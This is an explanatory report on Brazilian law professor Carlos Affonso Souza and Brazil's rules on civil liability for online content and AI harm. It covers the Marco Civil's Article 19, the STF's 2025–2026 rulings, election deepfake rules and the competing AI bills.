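# Carlos Affonso Souza on AI liability and Brazil's approach to AI regulation

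## Who Carlos Affonso Souza is and the law behind the debate

Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza is a Brazilian law professor who works on internet law, data protection, copyright and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He teaches at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) and co-founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), a research centre active in Brazilian debates on technology policy. His public statements address who is responsible for what people post online, who pays when an AI system causes harm, and how Brazil should write a law on AI. The first two are questions of civil liability, which is the duty to compensate someone for harm rather than face criminal punishment or a regulator's fine. The third also partly concerns civil liability, because any AI law must either change the existing rules on compensation or leave them alone.

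Souza trained in civil law, which covers contracts, property and compensation between private parties. He earned his first degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), then a master's and a doctorate at UERJ, according to Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers. He now teaches at both universities, and his profile on the legal information service DataGuidance, *Carlos Affonso Souza*, lists contract law, legal history, and law and technology among his subjects. RioMarket's speaker biography, *Carlos Affonso Souza*, lists him as professor of civil and digital law at UERJ, director of ITS Rio and partner in the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio Advogados. Earlier in his career he was vice-coordinator of the Center for Technology and Society at the Rio law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private university, according to the *Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza Statement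 of Interest* he gave to ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names.

Souza writes a column on law and technology for general readers in Tilt, the technology section of the Brazilian web portal UOL. Because he signs the column and speaks only for himself in it, it is better evidence of what he thinks than an institute's report or a client's testimony, although it has little room for legal detail.

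He also takes part in international forums where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss how to run the internet. He attended the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Japan in October 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Carlos Affonso Souza* lists him on the executive committee of the Network of Centers, a group of more than 100 internet research centres that ITS Rio led for two years from 2016.

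### ITS Rio and its funding

Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes ITS Rio as a non-profit association that works as an independent think tank. *Institute of Technology and Society of Rio*, an entry in Devex's directory of development organisations, gives 2013 as its founding year. Its mission is to help Brazil and the rest of the Global South make good use of digital technology and spread the benefits widely. It does research, sells courses and advocates policies on privacy, freedom of expression and access to knowledge. It has also joined the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, as a civil society member, according to the alliance's *ITS Rio joins GNI*.

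Much of ITS Rio's recent work is on AI. Its home page features reports on a possible AI safety institute for Brazil, on AI in the labour market, and on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. Souza directs the institute, but he may not hold every view in its reports. *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017) commits the institute to letting its members freely express different opinions.

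The same guidelines are the institute's main disclosure about its finances. No single funder may provide more than 20% of the total budget, and funds must come from several kinds of donor. A "significant and growing part" of the funding comes from course fees. Supporters may not interfere in how the institute runs a project or in the project's findings. An unpaid board makes the fundamental decisions, and an outside firm audits the accounts every year. ITS Rio has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities.

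The guidelines do not name the donors, but some donors have published their own figures. *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant*, from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, lists $575,000 over two years for work on blockchain, open data and algorithmic accountability, followed by $900,000 over three years from 2019. If Luminate paid the second grant in equal yearly parts, ITS Rio would have needed a budget of at least $1.5 million a year to stay under its own 20% cap. The Rockefeller Foundation, a US charity, gave smaller sums. Its *Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro* lists $275,000 for work on quadratic voting, a method that lets voters express how strongly they feel about an option. Its *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* lists $167,900, running to June 2025, for a debate on "technodiversity". This grant is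 the closest to this report's subject, since its stated concern is that AI regulation often disregards local values and cultures.

The cap stops the institute from depending on one donor, but several donors with the same commercial interest could still supply most of the budget between them. The requirement of plural funding works against that, but it sets no numerical limit.

### Speaking as an academic and speaking for Abranet

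Souza has addressed both houses of Brazil's Congress on AI, in different capacities. In October 2018 he spoke as an academic at a hearing of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Chamber filed his slides under UERJ, but the last slide gives his ITS Rio email address. No client is mentioned in the slides. In his presentation, *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação*, he told the deputies that Brazilian law already contained important rules on liability and data protection.

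The second appearance was on 26 October 2023, before a temporary Senate committee that was examining PL 2338/2023, a bill that sets duties for AI businesses by level of risk. Ten speakers had ten minutes each. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), lists two of them, Leonardo Netto Parentoni and Ana Carla Bliacheriene, as university professors. It lists Souza, who joined by video and spoke last, as a consultant to the Brazilian Internet Association (Abranet). Souza confirmed this at the start of his speech, telling the senators that he was there to represent Abranet. (The chair called him the association's "coordinator" when thanking him at the end. This looks like a slip, since the same chair had introduced him as a consultant.)

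Souza told the committee that Abranet, a trade association, began in 1996 and had more than 400 members, including financial technology and payment companies, internet access providers, content providers and digital platforms. Companies like these build AI products or use them in their services, so many would be defendants if Congress made it easier to claim compensation for harm from AI. The association therefore has a direct financial interest in the liability rules, which a professor speaking as a professor doesn't have in the same way.

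Souza testified as a consultant for an association, so he presented a position that its members could accept. The testimony alone doesn't establish that he holds these views personally, or that he would have chosen the same points if he had been speaking for himself. He may well agree with all of it, and it would be odd for a law professor to defend in public a reading of a bill that he thought was wrong. His omissions are even weaker evidence of his views, because a speaker with ten minutes and a client's priorities will leave out plenty that he believes.

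Souza's wording doesn't reliably show which parts of the speech were Abranet's views and which were his own. He attributed one passage, a request for better coordination between the branches of government, to the association's recent positions. Elsewhere he often said "it seems to me", but given how he opened, that is weak evidence that the rest was personal opinion. A better check is whether he has made the same point under his own name, in an article, a column or an academic talk. If he has, the testimony adds some confirmation that he holds that view; otherwise, the point is best credited to Abranet.

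### Who pays for harm under Brazilian law

In his 2018 slides, Souza sorts the Brazilian rules on liability into two groups. The general rules are in the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code. The special rules are in two newer laws, the Marco Civil (Brazil's 2014 internet law) and the LGPD (its 2018 data protection law). None of the four was written with AI in mind, but a court hearing a claim about an AI system has to start from them.

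The Civil Code (Law 10.406/2002) starts from fault. Under articles 186 and 927, a person who violates another's right and causes harm, whether deliberately or through negligence or recklessness, must repair it. This is fault-based liability, in Portuguese *responsabilidade subjetiva*. A claimant has to establish three things:

- that they suffered harm, which can be financial, physical or moral (distress or damage to reputation, for example);
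- that the defendant's conduct caused it;
- that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally.

In Brazil, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, so if nobody can show whether the defendant was careless, the claimant loses. But Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge shift the burden when one party would find the proof excessively difficult to obtain, or when the other party can obtain it much more easily.

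Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the claimant still has to prove harm and causation but not fault, so it doesn't matter how careful the defendant was. The sole paragraph of article 927 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability where a statute calls for it, or where the activity the defendant normally carries on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. The second ground is deliberately open. The Code doesn't list risky activities, so judges decide case by case what qualifies, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether running an AI system does.

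The Consumer Defence Code (Law 8.078/1990) goes further by making manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable without fault for harm from defective products (article 12), and businesses liable without fault for harm from defective services (article 14). The main exception is for independent professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they are at fault. A product or service is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, given how the business presents it, its reasonably foreseeable uses and risks, and when it was supplied. A product is not defective merely because a better one is later released.

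A business can still avoid liability if it proves that there was no defect, or that the fault lay exclusively with the consumer or a third party. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. On the question of defect, the statute itself puts the burden of proof on the business. If several businesses contributed to the harm, the consumer can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the businesses then settle their shares among themselves.

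Suppose a delivery company's robot fails to brake on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. Under the fault rule, the pedestrian has to show that the company was careless, for instance that it ignored earlier reports of brake trouble. If the company tested and maintained the robot properly and nobody could have foreseen the failure, the pedestrian bears the cost of the injury. Under the strict rule, the company pays however careful it was. Both rules require that the robot caused the injury, so the claim fails if the pedestrian had tripped on the kerb before the robot arrived.

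The pedestrian in this example bought nothing but could probably still rely on the Consumer Defence Code, because article 17 treats every victim of an accident caused by a defective product or service as a consumer. Without that article, the pedestrian would have to prove fault or persuade a judge that running delivery robots is a risky activity under article 927.

Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, who also spoke at the 2023 Senate hearing, gave a similar summary. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she called fault the general rule and told the senators that consumer law already applies strict liability and a reversed burden of proof, including where the product uses AI. This is broadly right but slightly oversimplifies the burden of proof. Except on the question of defect, the reversal isn't automatic. Article 6 of the Consumer Defence Code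 lets the judge order it when the consumer's account is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage in producing evidence.

Much therefore depends on whether the injured party counts as a consumer. The Code's basic definition covers a person or company that acquires or uses a product or service as its final recipient. A company that buys software to build into its own product usually doesn't meet this definition and has to rely on its contract and the Civil Code. But courts sometimes extend consumer protection to a small business that is plainly the weaker party.

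The LGPD (Law 13.709/2018) governs how companies, public bodies and individuals collect, use and share personal data. Souza noted in 2018 that it mostly affects how someone assembles a database but can also apply to how an algorithm operates. The Marco Civil has a separate liability rule for content that users post on internet platforms.

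## Who answers for content posted online

Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, a law Souza helped design, a social network in Brazil was generally liable for a user's unlawful post only if it disobeyed a court order to take the post down. The rule took effect in 2014, and Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) sharply narrowed it in June 2025.

### Drafting the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil began as an alternative to criminal legislation. In 2007 Congress was considering a cybercrime bill while Brazilians were still arguing about a YouTube video of the television presenter Daniela Cicarelli. According to ITS Rio's *Law and Internet in Brazil* (2018), people couldn't even agree on who was responsible for uploading it, so criminal penalties looked premature. Civil society groups proposed a civil framework that would cover net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic), data protection and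 the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people post.

In a brief to the STF that Souza co-signed as the institute's vice-president, ITS Rio (2016) said that its founding directors, Souza, Ronaldo Lemos and Sérgio Branco, took part directly in conceiving the law. They worked on it for more than seven years. The Ministry of Justice invited them as experts to help analyse the public's comments on the draft, and they later spoke at hearings in Congress. ITS Rio had a reason to play up its founders' importance, because it was asking the court to let it join a case as an outside adviser, but its claims are specific and concern public events.

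The public comments came through an online consultation. In their 2017 article *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights*, Souza, Steibel and Lemos called the consultation the federal government's first attempt to crowdsource a bill.

Under the first draft of the law, a platform could become liable by ignoring a complaint. The drafters added the court-order rule during the second round of consultation because they thought court decisions of the time already encouraged platforms to delete material whenever anyone objected to it. Souza later wrote the chapter on intermediary liability in *Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights*, a guide to the law by Lemos, Branco and colleagues (2018).

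### How Article 19 worked

Suppose a café owner finds a post that falsely accuses her of poisoning a customer. She could report it to the platform, which could take it down under its own rules. If the platform refused, it owed her nothing, however clear her complaint was.

Her next step was to go to a judge, and she could use a small claims court. The judge could order removal before any trial if her case looked plausible and delay threatened further harm. The order had to identify the post clearly enough for the platform to find it; otherwise it was void. If the platform removed the post by the judge's deadline, it still owed nothing, even for the weeks the post had circulated. If it missed the deadline, it became liable for the harm, unless its service was technically unable to remove the post. The café owner could also sue the post's author at any point, if she could find out who it was.

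Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, list two exceptions. Under Article 21, when intimate images were shared without consent, a notice from the person shown was enough to make a platform liable if it then failed to act. The other exception was copyright, which the Marco Civil left to separate legislation.

In March 2023, a speaker who had led a statistical study of lawsuits under the Marco Civil told an STF hearing that Article 19 was partly meant to slow the growth in lawsuits, speed up existing ones and make claimants specify what they wanted removed. ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023) is a record of the hearing.

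### The argument for a court order

Souza and the rule's other defenders start with a platform's incentives. Suppose a post accusing a builder of fraud earns the platform R$1 in advertising, and its lawyers see a 5% chance that a court would find the post unlawful and award the builder R$10,000. If the platform could have to pay that award because it ignored the builder's complaint, keeping the post would cost it R$500 on average. It would therefore delete the post, even though the post is 95% likely to be lawful. Under Article 19, it could wait for a judge's decision without legal risk.

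The defenders also argue that judges, rather than companies, should decide what is unlawful. A platform may not have the evidence needed to tell whether the accusation against the builder is defamatory. A judge can hear both sides and has to give reasons, and the loser can appeal. If both premises hold, the law should make a platform liable for disobeying a judge's order, but not for rejecting a complaint.

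The incentive is real, but its size is hard to measure because someone would have to work out how many deleted posts were lawful. The point about judges is narrow because platforms delete posts every day under their own terms of service, and Article 19 never stopped them, as CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre a constitucionalidade do artigo 19 do Marco Civil* points out. (CGI.br is Brazil's internet steering committee, which brings together government, business, academics and civil society.) So the article kept the law from pushing companies to delete posts, but it gave little help to users whose lawful posts a company chose to remove.

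The main objection is that a post can reach millions of people before a judge reads the file, while the platform sells advertising around it. A later order can't undo that reach. Almeida (2025), in *Big Tech, the Supreme Court and Brazil's New Era of Civil Liability*, says the article gave big technology companies near-total immunity. Gentil (2026), in *O Decreto 12.975*, argues that platforms profit from mass circulation but have long resisted responsibility in proportion to the harm their business models cause.

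Provisional orders partly solved the problem, but the victim still had to go to court while the platform could wait. Article 19 treated accusations of fraud and images of child abuse alike, although the defenders' argument is much stronger for the accusations. Deciding whether a builder is a fraud takes evidence, but a moderator can usually recognise an image of child abuse on sight, so acting on a complaint about one puts little lawful speech at risk.

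### What the STF decided in June 2025

The STF ruled on 26 June 2025, by eight votes to three, in two cases about insults. In one, somebody had created a fake Facebook profile in another person's name and used it to offend people. In the other, users of Orkut, a now-defunct social network, had set up a community to mock a teacher as "ugly" and "unbearable". Both platforms had refused to act on the victim's complaint but removed the material once a court ordered it, so they argued that they owed no compensation under Article 19.

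The court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional because its general rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Supreme Court ruling redefines framework for platform liability*, the court drew on the idea that the state must actively protect constitutional rights, including against private parties. A law that only prevents government censorship could therefore still be inadequate.

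Until Congress passes a new law, different rules apply to different material. STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* sets them out:

| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general, and fake accounts | If it fails to remove the material after a complaint |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | If it disobeys a court order |
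| Email, closed video or voice meetings, and private messages | If it disobeys a court order |
| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution networks | Even without a complaint, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Seven listed groups of serious crimes | If its measures to prevent or remove such content fail systemically |
| Online marketplaces | As the Consumer Defence Code provides |

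The serious crimes include terrorism, human trafficking, child sexual abuse material, incitement to discrimination and certain attacks on democracy. A single illegal post of this kind doesn't prove a systemic failure, but the platform must still act if someone complains about it.

For paid promotion, the court reasoned that a platform approves the advertisements it runs, so it can't easily claim it didn't know about them. The platform has to show that it took care, which is a lighter burden than strict liability, an approach the court expressly ruled out across the whole decision.

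The decision kept the need for a court order in cases where it is hardest to tell from the post alone whether it is unlawful. A teacher in the same position today would probably still need one, because the insults attacked her honour. But once a court has ordered a post removed, every social network has to remove identical copies on request. The victim of the fake profile gained more, because a complaint about a fake account is now enough without a court order.

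Outside honour cases, over-removal remains a worry. In *Brazil's Supreme Court justices agree to make social media companies liable*, Savarese and Hughes (2025) reported critics' warnings that platforms would take down questionable material pre-emptively. One clause adds to that pressure by giving platforms less to lose from removing too much than from removing too little. If a platform removes a post under the rules on serious crimes and a court later restores it, the platform owes the author no compensation.

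### The 2026 clarification

After the parties asked the court to clarify the ruling, it gave its final decision on 17 June 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil* (2026). The revised wording comes from Justice Dias Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada*, which changed the balance in both directions and also records which justices were outvoted on which points.

The main gain for victims is joint liability, which lets them claim the full amount directly from the platform. Article 21 made the platform liable only secondarily, after the user who posted the material. The new text also gives platforms a defence. A platform that examines a complaint with particular care can avoid liability by showing reasonable doubt about whether the material was unlawful. This answers part of the over-removal argument, because a company no longer has to delete every doubtful post to be safe. But a company with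 millions of complaints may still delete doubtful posts, because documenting a careful review costs more than removing them.

The court also extended the court-order rule from crimes against honour to civil wrongs against honour and to other services that don't interfere in the flow of information. This partly addresses a concern of CGI.br, which had told the court that the internet is much broader than social networks and big technology companies.

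WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026), an entry in Stanford's database of intermediary liability law, confirms that the ruling applies from 5 August 2025, with exceptions for continuing acts and for cases in which courts had already issued a final decision. Platforms had 60 days from publication of the minutes of the 2026 judgment to set up the measures against serious crimes.

The federal government had meanwhile issued two decrees, 12,975 and 12,976. According to Gentil, Decree 12,975 requires platforms to have legal representation in Brazil, permanent complaint channels and systems for managing risk. The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces the new duties. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* calls this choice consistent with the agency's existing role under Brazil's law on children online. The STF's revised text recognises that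 the executive can regulate the subject. Trench Rossi's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers liability* says this may allude to the decrees.

### Bots and the limits of Pegabot

A claimant who relies on the rule about artificial distribution has to show that such a network spread the material. ITS Rio had worked on a related problem with Pegabot, a public tool that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. It combined public signals, such as the account's profile details and posting pattern, into a percentage.

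A high score means that an account behaves like known bots, but some enthusiastic humans behave that way too. If a tool catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans, and 5% of accounts are bots, then checking 1,000 accounts would flag 45 bots and 95 humans. About two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to humans. Even a correct score can't identify who runs the account or show that it belongs to a coordinated network. Automation also doesn't make a post unlawful, as many bots post ordinary content such as weather reports. A court would need other evidence, such as the platform's login records.

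### Is a chatbot's answer third-party content?

Article 19 covers harm from content "generated by third parties". Congress chose those words in 2014, when users supplied most of the material on platforms. If someone now asks a chatbot about a local dentist and it wrongly replies that the dentist has a conviction for fraud, the company's model wrote the accusation, and the user only asked a question.

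The company could argue that the answer is still third-party content, because the model learned from other people's writing and responded to a user's request. This argument is plausible when a chatbot copies a passage from a newspaper and links to it, since the newspaper wrote the words and the dentist can sue it. The argument is harder to apply to a summary, because the error may come from the newspaper or from the model's rewording.

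The argument fails for an invented conviction. No user or newspaper made the claim, so treating it as third-party content would leave the dentist with no author to sue. Article 19 could reasonably protect the platform partly because someone else was answerable for the words. An answer the model composes is better read as the company's own content. The dentist's claim would then fall under the ordinary rules on harm from AI products, and the company couldn't insist on a court order first.

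If a user gets a chatbot to write an insult and then posts it on a social network, the post is ordinary third-party content for the network, because the user chose to publish it. A company that runs both the network and the chatbot could be host of the post and maker of the text in the same case.

The STF's decision doesn't settle the question. The 2025 text listed "chatbot" beside "robots" as an example of an artificial distribution network, so the word referred to software that spreads material rather than software that answers questions. Toffoli's revised text drops the word and refers to artificial mechanisms for spreading unlawful content. The 2026 extension of the court-order rule won't help most chatbot companies, because a service that writes the answer plainly interferes in the flow of information.

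### Deepfakes in the 2026 election

The STF left in place the special election rules set by Congress and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazilian elections and judges disputes about them. In 2024 the TSE banned campaigns from using deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered audio or video that imitates a person, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person imitated consents. Other AI-made campaign material needs a label, and platforms can share liability if they don't promptly remove material that breaks the labelling rules during the campaign.

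The October 2026 general election put the ban under pressure. In June, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques of the TSE called for preventive measures against deepfakes and voter manipulation (Coutinho, 2026, *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*). On 18 August, the TSE's justices met behind closed doors to agree on an approach before deciding the campaign's first deepfake cases (Richter, 2026, *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*). A week later, Justice André Mendonça ordered the removal of a video with images of Senator Flávio Bolsonaro and, in the same decision, proposed a general legal test (Agência Brasil, 2026, *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE*). Mendonça and the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, both dissented from the STF's 2025 decision on Article 19.

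The leading case was about an AI-generated video of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. Vital (2026), in *TSE Julga Vídeo de Bolsonaro feito com IA*, noted that it could set new limits on AI in campaigns. Before the judgment, Correio do Povo wrote in *TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais* that it expected the court to uphold the ban even for a video that carried a warning. One practical reason for that position is that anyone who reposts a clip can crop the warning out. However, a blanket ban also covers obvious satire and videos that a candidate openly authorised.

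### Blocking a whole service

Courts have sometimes blocked entire services rather than single posts. In 2015 and 2016, several judges ordered WhatsApp offline after it failed to hand over user data. In the brief that Souza co-signed, ITS Rio called such blocking unnecessary and disproportionate, and compared it to closing the postal service because some letters carried unlawful messages. The institute argued that the Marco Civil allowed judges to suspend a company's handling of data but not to cut off the app, and that fines and prosecution were the proper response to disobedience. Those remedies are harder to use against a company with no office or representative in the country. X had neither in 2024, when an STF justice suspended it after it defied court orders. It stayed offline for 40 days, according to The Jakarta Post's *Brazil makes social media directly liable for illegal content*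 (2025). The STF's 2025 decision requires platforms operating in Brazil to keep a representative there who is empowered to carry out court orders and pay fines.

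## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Article 19 covered what users write, so it is no help to a patient whose tumour a diagnostic system misses or a pedestrian whom a driverless car hits. Souza spoke about AI regulation more broadly in October 2018, before either of the AI bills existed. Souza made eight points to the Chamber of Deputies:

1. AI is a matter of law, society, economics and technology at once.
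2. It can make legislators and administrators more efficient.
3. It increases information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows much more than the other.
4. The discussion has to include every sector.
5. Brazil should take account of other jurisdictions and their national strategies.
6. Brazilian law already contains important elements on liability and data protection.
7. Regulation can steer AI towards a positive social impact.
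8. It will do so only alongside a discussion of the ethics that should guide AI.

The claim about existing law matters most for liability. But the only liability rule that Souza quoted in full to support it was Article 19, which wouldn't help the patient or the pedestrian. On data protection, he pointed to human review of automated decisions and to the "right to explanation". The LGPD was then two months old, and a 2019 change to it removed the requirement that a person carry out the review. People can still ask for a review, but a company may let another program do it.

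The slides also mention a liability regime that balances innovation and protection, in a list about national AI strategies that includes visas for foreign researchers and more transparency from foreign companies. It isn't clear whether Souza was recommending these items or reporting what other countries were doing. The phrase could describe either fault-based or strict liability, since supporters of each call their preferred rule balanced.

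Souza also asked whether a company that uses an automated caller must tell the consumer that part of the conversation isn't human. Pacheco (2023) later proposed such a duty in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. Article 7 of the bill would give people the right to know in advance that an interaction is automated.

### Robots, fiction and the people behind them

Souza and Jordan Vinícius de Oliveira's essay "Sobre os ombros de robôs?" ("On the shoulders of robots?") appeared in *Inteligência artificial e direito* (Frazão and Mulholland, 2019). Its subtitle places AI between fascination and disappointment. Souza and Oliveira ask whether AI is a glass half full or half empty in health, security, work, justice, transport and sexual relations. They then consider lessons from earlier technologies and call for a balanced view.

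The essay came out about three years before ChatGPT, so any picture of AI's abilities from that time needs updating. Harm is now well documented in two of the essay's six areas. In *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, Gastaldo (2025), a state attorney in São Paulo, cites a press report that crashes involving Teslas on autopilot had killed 17 people in the United States by June 2023. Gastaldo also describes innocent Brazilians jailed for weeks or months because a facial recognition system confused them with someone else.

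A journal article that Souza wrote with three other lawyers, *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* (Doneda, Mendes and colleagues, 2018), is also partly out of date. They drew on the American law professor Jack Balkin, who describes robots as substitutes for people in particular tasks, such as driving a car or booking a haircut. They thought a machine that could do all of these was still very far off. General-purpose AI agents now make bookings, do research and complete long programming jobs, so the idea of a machine limited to one task no longer fits software, though it still fits most physical robots.

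In the same article, Doneda and colleagues discussed the influence of science fiction, observing that people first picture AI as a humanoid robot, although most of it recommends songs, sorts social media posts or finds routes through traffic. They also noted that lawyers and ethicists still discuss Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. This matters for liability because a robot with a face looks like the culprit, and the company that decided to use it is easier to overlook.

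Souza and Vinicius Padrão examine the role of human conduct in AI-related harm in a chapter on civil liability and the "new Turks", published in Tepedino and Silva's *O Direito Civil na era da inteligência artificial* (2020). The phrase seems to allude to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player hidden inside. They discuss unpredictable errors, the new vulnerabilities that come with digitalisation, and the human factor in discrimination.

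Discrimination is the easiest of these to trace back to a person. If a company trains a hiring system on the records of managers who preferred men, the system will probably prefer men too, and the claimant can blame whoever chose the records. Unpredictable errors are harder, because under a fault rule the victim loses if nobody could have foreseen the error, even though people built, sold and used the system. So tracing the human conduct behind a system doesn't by itself settle which liability rule to use.

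### Should a robot be a legal person?

One proposal for unpredictable errors is to make the robot itself liable. In early 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a form of legal personhood for autonomous robots, which some call "electronic personality". A legal person can hold rights, duties and property, as people and companies do. Souza and his three co-authors, one of whom worked on privacy policy at Facebook, examined the proposal in their 2018 article. The article is good evidence of a position Souza was willing to sign, but it doesn't show which parts were his.

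The argument for robot personhood starts with a gap in the law. A robot that learns from its surroundings may do something its programmers never imagined, and the victim may not know whether to sue the manufacturer, the programmer or the company that used it. According to Doneda and colleagues, the European proposal was much more about compensating victims than about any general view of what an intelligent robot is.

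A victim who can't tell which of three companies is responsible can sue all three, and a consumer can claim the full amount from any of them that contributed to the harm. Gastaldo argues that a machine's autonomy doesn't change the legal position for now, because somebody developed the machine or put it to use for a purpose. There is a liability gap only where the victim has to prove fault and no company was careless.

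The next step is an analogy with companies and foundations. The law treats a foundation, which is a pool of assets set aside for a purpose, as a person, so it could do the same for a robot. Doneda and colleagues took the analogy seriously and noted that concerns about property had also led the law to create companies. They thought robots differed from foundations in having bodies and in drawing people into something like a social relationship. The analogy shows that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, but not that victims would be better off.

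A robot held liable would also need money to pay damages. It owns nothing until somebody gives it money or lets it keep what it earns, so its maker or owner would have to fund it. Doneda and colleagues asked who would manage the robot's assets, and whether broad insurance would protect victims more efficiently than a new kind of legal person. The Parliament's own resolution mentioned compulsory registration and insurance for robots.

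Legal personhood for robots has a further problem, which Souza and his co-authors did not raise. Suppose an owner puts R$50,000 into a robot's account and the robot causes R$200,000 of harm. If the robot is liable instead of its maker and owner, the victim loses R$150,000, and the maker has less reason to build a safer robot. If the maker and owner stay liable too, the victim can recover everything, but personhood adds only a R$50,000 fund, which compulsory insurance could have provided. In *Robôs como pessoas*, Negri (2020) also saw several risks in the European proposal, especially given a wider tendency to extend legal personhood.

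Doneda and colleagues concluded that personhood didn't seem to be the only way to deal with harm from robots, and was perhaps not the best. But they didn't reject it, and called it a solution that was seriously emerging on the horizon. They wanted lawyers to look beyond compensation and ask, for instance, whether a sick person has a right not to be cared for by a robot. They also asked whether the law might stop treating robots as mere things, as France and Portugal had done with animals.

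The debate is older than the European proposal. Divino (2021), in *Inteligência Artificial como sujeito de direito*, notes that it intensified after a 1992 essay by the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum, and especially after the Parliament's resolution. Supporters of personhood can probably best answer the insurance argument by pointing out that liability insurance pays only when an insured party is liable, so a court still has to decide who that is. Giving the robot its own legal duties would settle that question, but making the owner strictly liable would also settle it and is much simpler. Lawmakers could also require owners to ring-fence assets for claims without making the robot a person. Tepedino and Silva's edited collection has chapters on both ring-fenced assets and compulsory insurance.

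The European Parliament had itself moved away from the idea by October 2020, when it called for rules making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The original PL 2338/2023 also kept liability with people and companies. Under article 27, the supplier or operator that causes harm must repair it in full, whatever the system's degree of autonomy.

### Three liability rules

Brazil's two AI bills have produced three different answers on liability, because the Senate rewrote the later bill before approving it.

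PL 21/2020 made liability depend on fault by default. Gastaldo cites article 6, item VI, as the source of the rule and describes the dispute over it. In October 2021, a group of jurists warned the Senate in an open letter that the rule would make it practically impossible to prove fault against the businesses that develop and operate AI, and that nobody would end up responsible. In February 2022, another group replied that strict liability discourages companies from investing in the technology and using it. The version the Chamber passed kept strict liability for harm to consumers but limited each business's share to its actual part in the harm.

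Pacheco's original bill, PL 2338/2023, tied liability to risk. Under article 27, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, in proportion to their part in the harm. For other systems, the bill presumed that the defendant was at fault, so the defendant would have to prove that it took proper care. Article 28 allowed a few defences, for example that the harm was entirely the fault of the victim or a third party. Article 29 kept consumer claims under the Consumer Defence Code.

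The text the Senate approved in December 2024 dropped both the strict rule and the general presumption of fault. Consumer claims stay under the Consumer Defence Code, and other claims fall under the Civil Code and special laws. When deciding which regime applies, a judge considers how autonomous and risky the system is and what kind of business is involved. The judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

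### An invented example: the missed tumour

Suppose a private clinic buys a system that reads breast scans. The system marks a patient's scan as clear, and the clinic's radiologist accepts the result. Eleven months later another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan. The delay costs the patient R$200,000 in extra treatment and lost income. Investigators find that the supplier's latest update causes the system to misread images from one brand of scanner.

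The patient paid for a health service, so she is a consumer and can rely on strict liability under all three texts. She still has to show that the service was defective and that the delay caused her losses. One missed tumour may not be enough to show a defect, since no diagnostic method finds every tumour, but the faulty update makes the defect easier to show.

The clinic might blame the radiologist. Brazilian courts generally hold a hospital liable for a doctor's professional error only if the doctor was at fault, and a careful doctor could have missed this tumour too. Article 11 of the original PL 2338/2023 could also help the clinic, because it requires a human to make the final decision when life or physical safety is at risk. But article 17 lists tools that assist diagnosis as high-risk, and article 27 would make the clinic strictly liable as the operator of such a system. The clinic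 would then find it much harder to avoid liability by blaming the radiologist.

How much she can collect from the clinic also depends on the bill. Suppose a court finds the supplier 75% responsible and the clinic 25%. Under PL 21/2020, the clinic might owe her only R$50,000, and if the supplier had gone bankrupt, she would lose the other R$150,000. The original PL 2338/2023 has a similar limit, but because it preserves consumer law, she could argue that the clinic owes her the full R$200,000. The Senate's text leaves the ordinary consumer rule in place, so she could claim the full amount from either business.

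The differences are larger when the clinic pays the patient and then tries to recover R$150,000 from the supplier. In this example, the clinic doesn't count as a consumer, the contract doesn't cover the point, and the supplier tested the update as carefully as anyone could expect.

| Text | Patient's claim against the clinic | Clinic's claim against the careful supplier |
|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020 | Strict liability, possibly only for the clinic's share | Probably fails, because the supplier wasn't at fault |
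| Original PL 2338/2023 | Strict liability | Probably succeeds, because the system is high-risk |
| Senate text of December 2024 | Strict liability under consumer law | Uncertain; succeeds if the judge treats the activity as inherently risky under the Civil Code |

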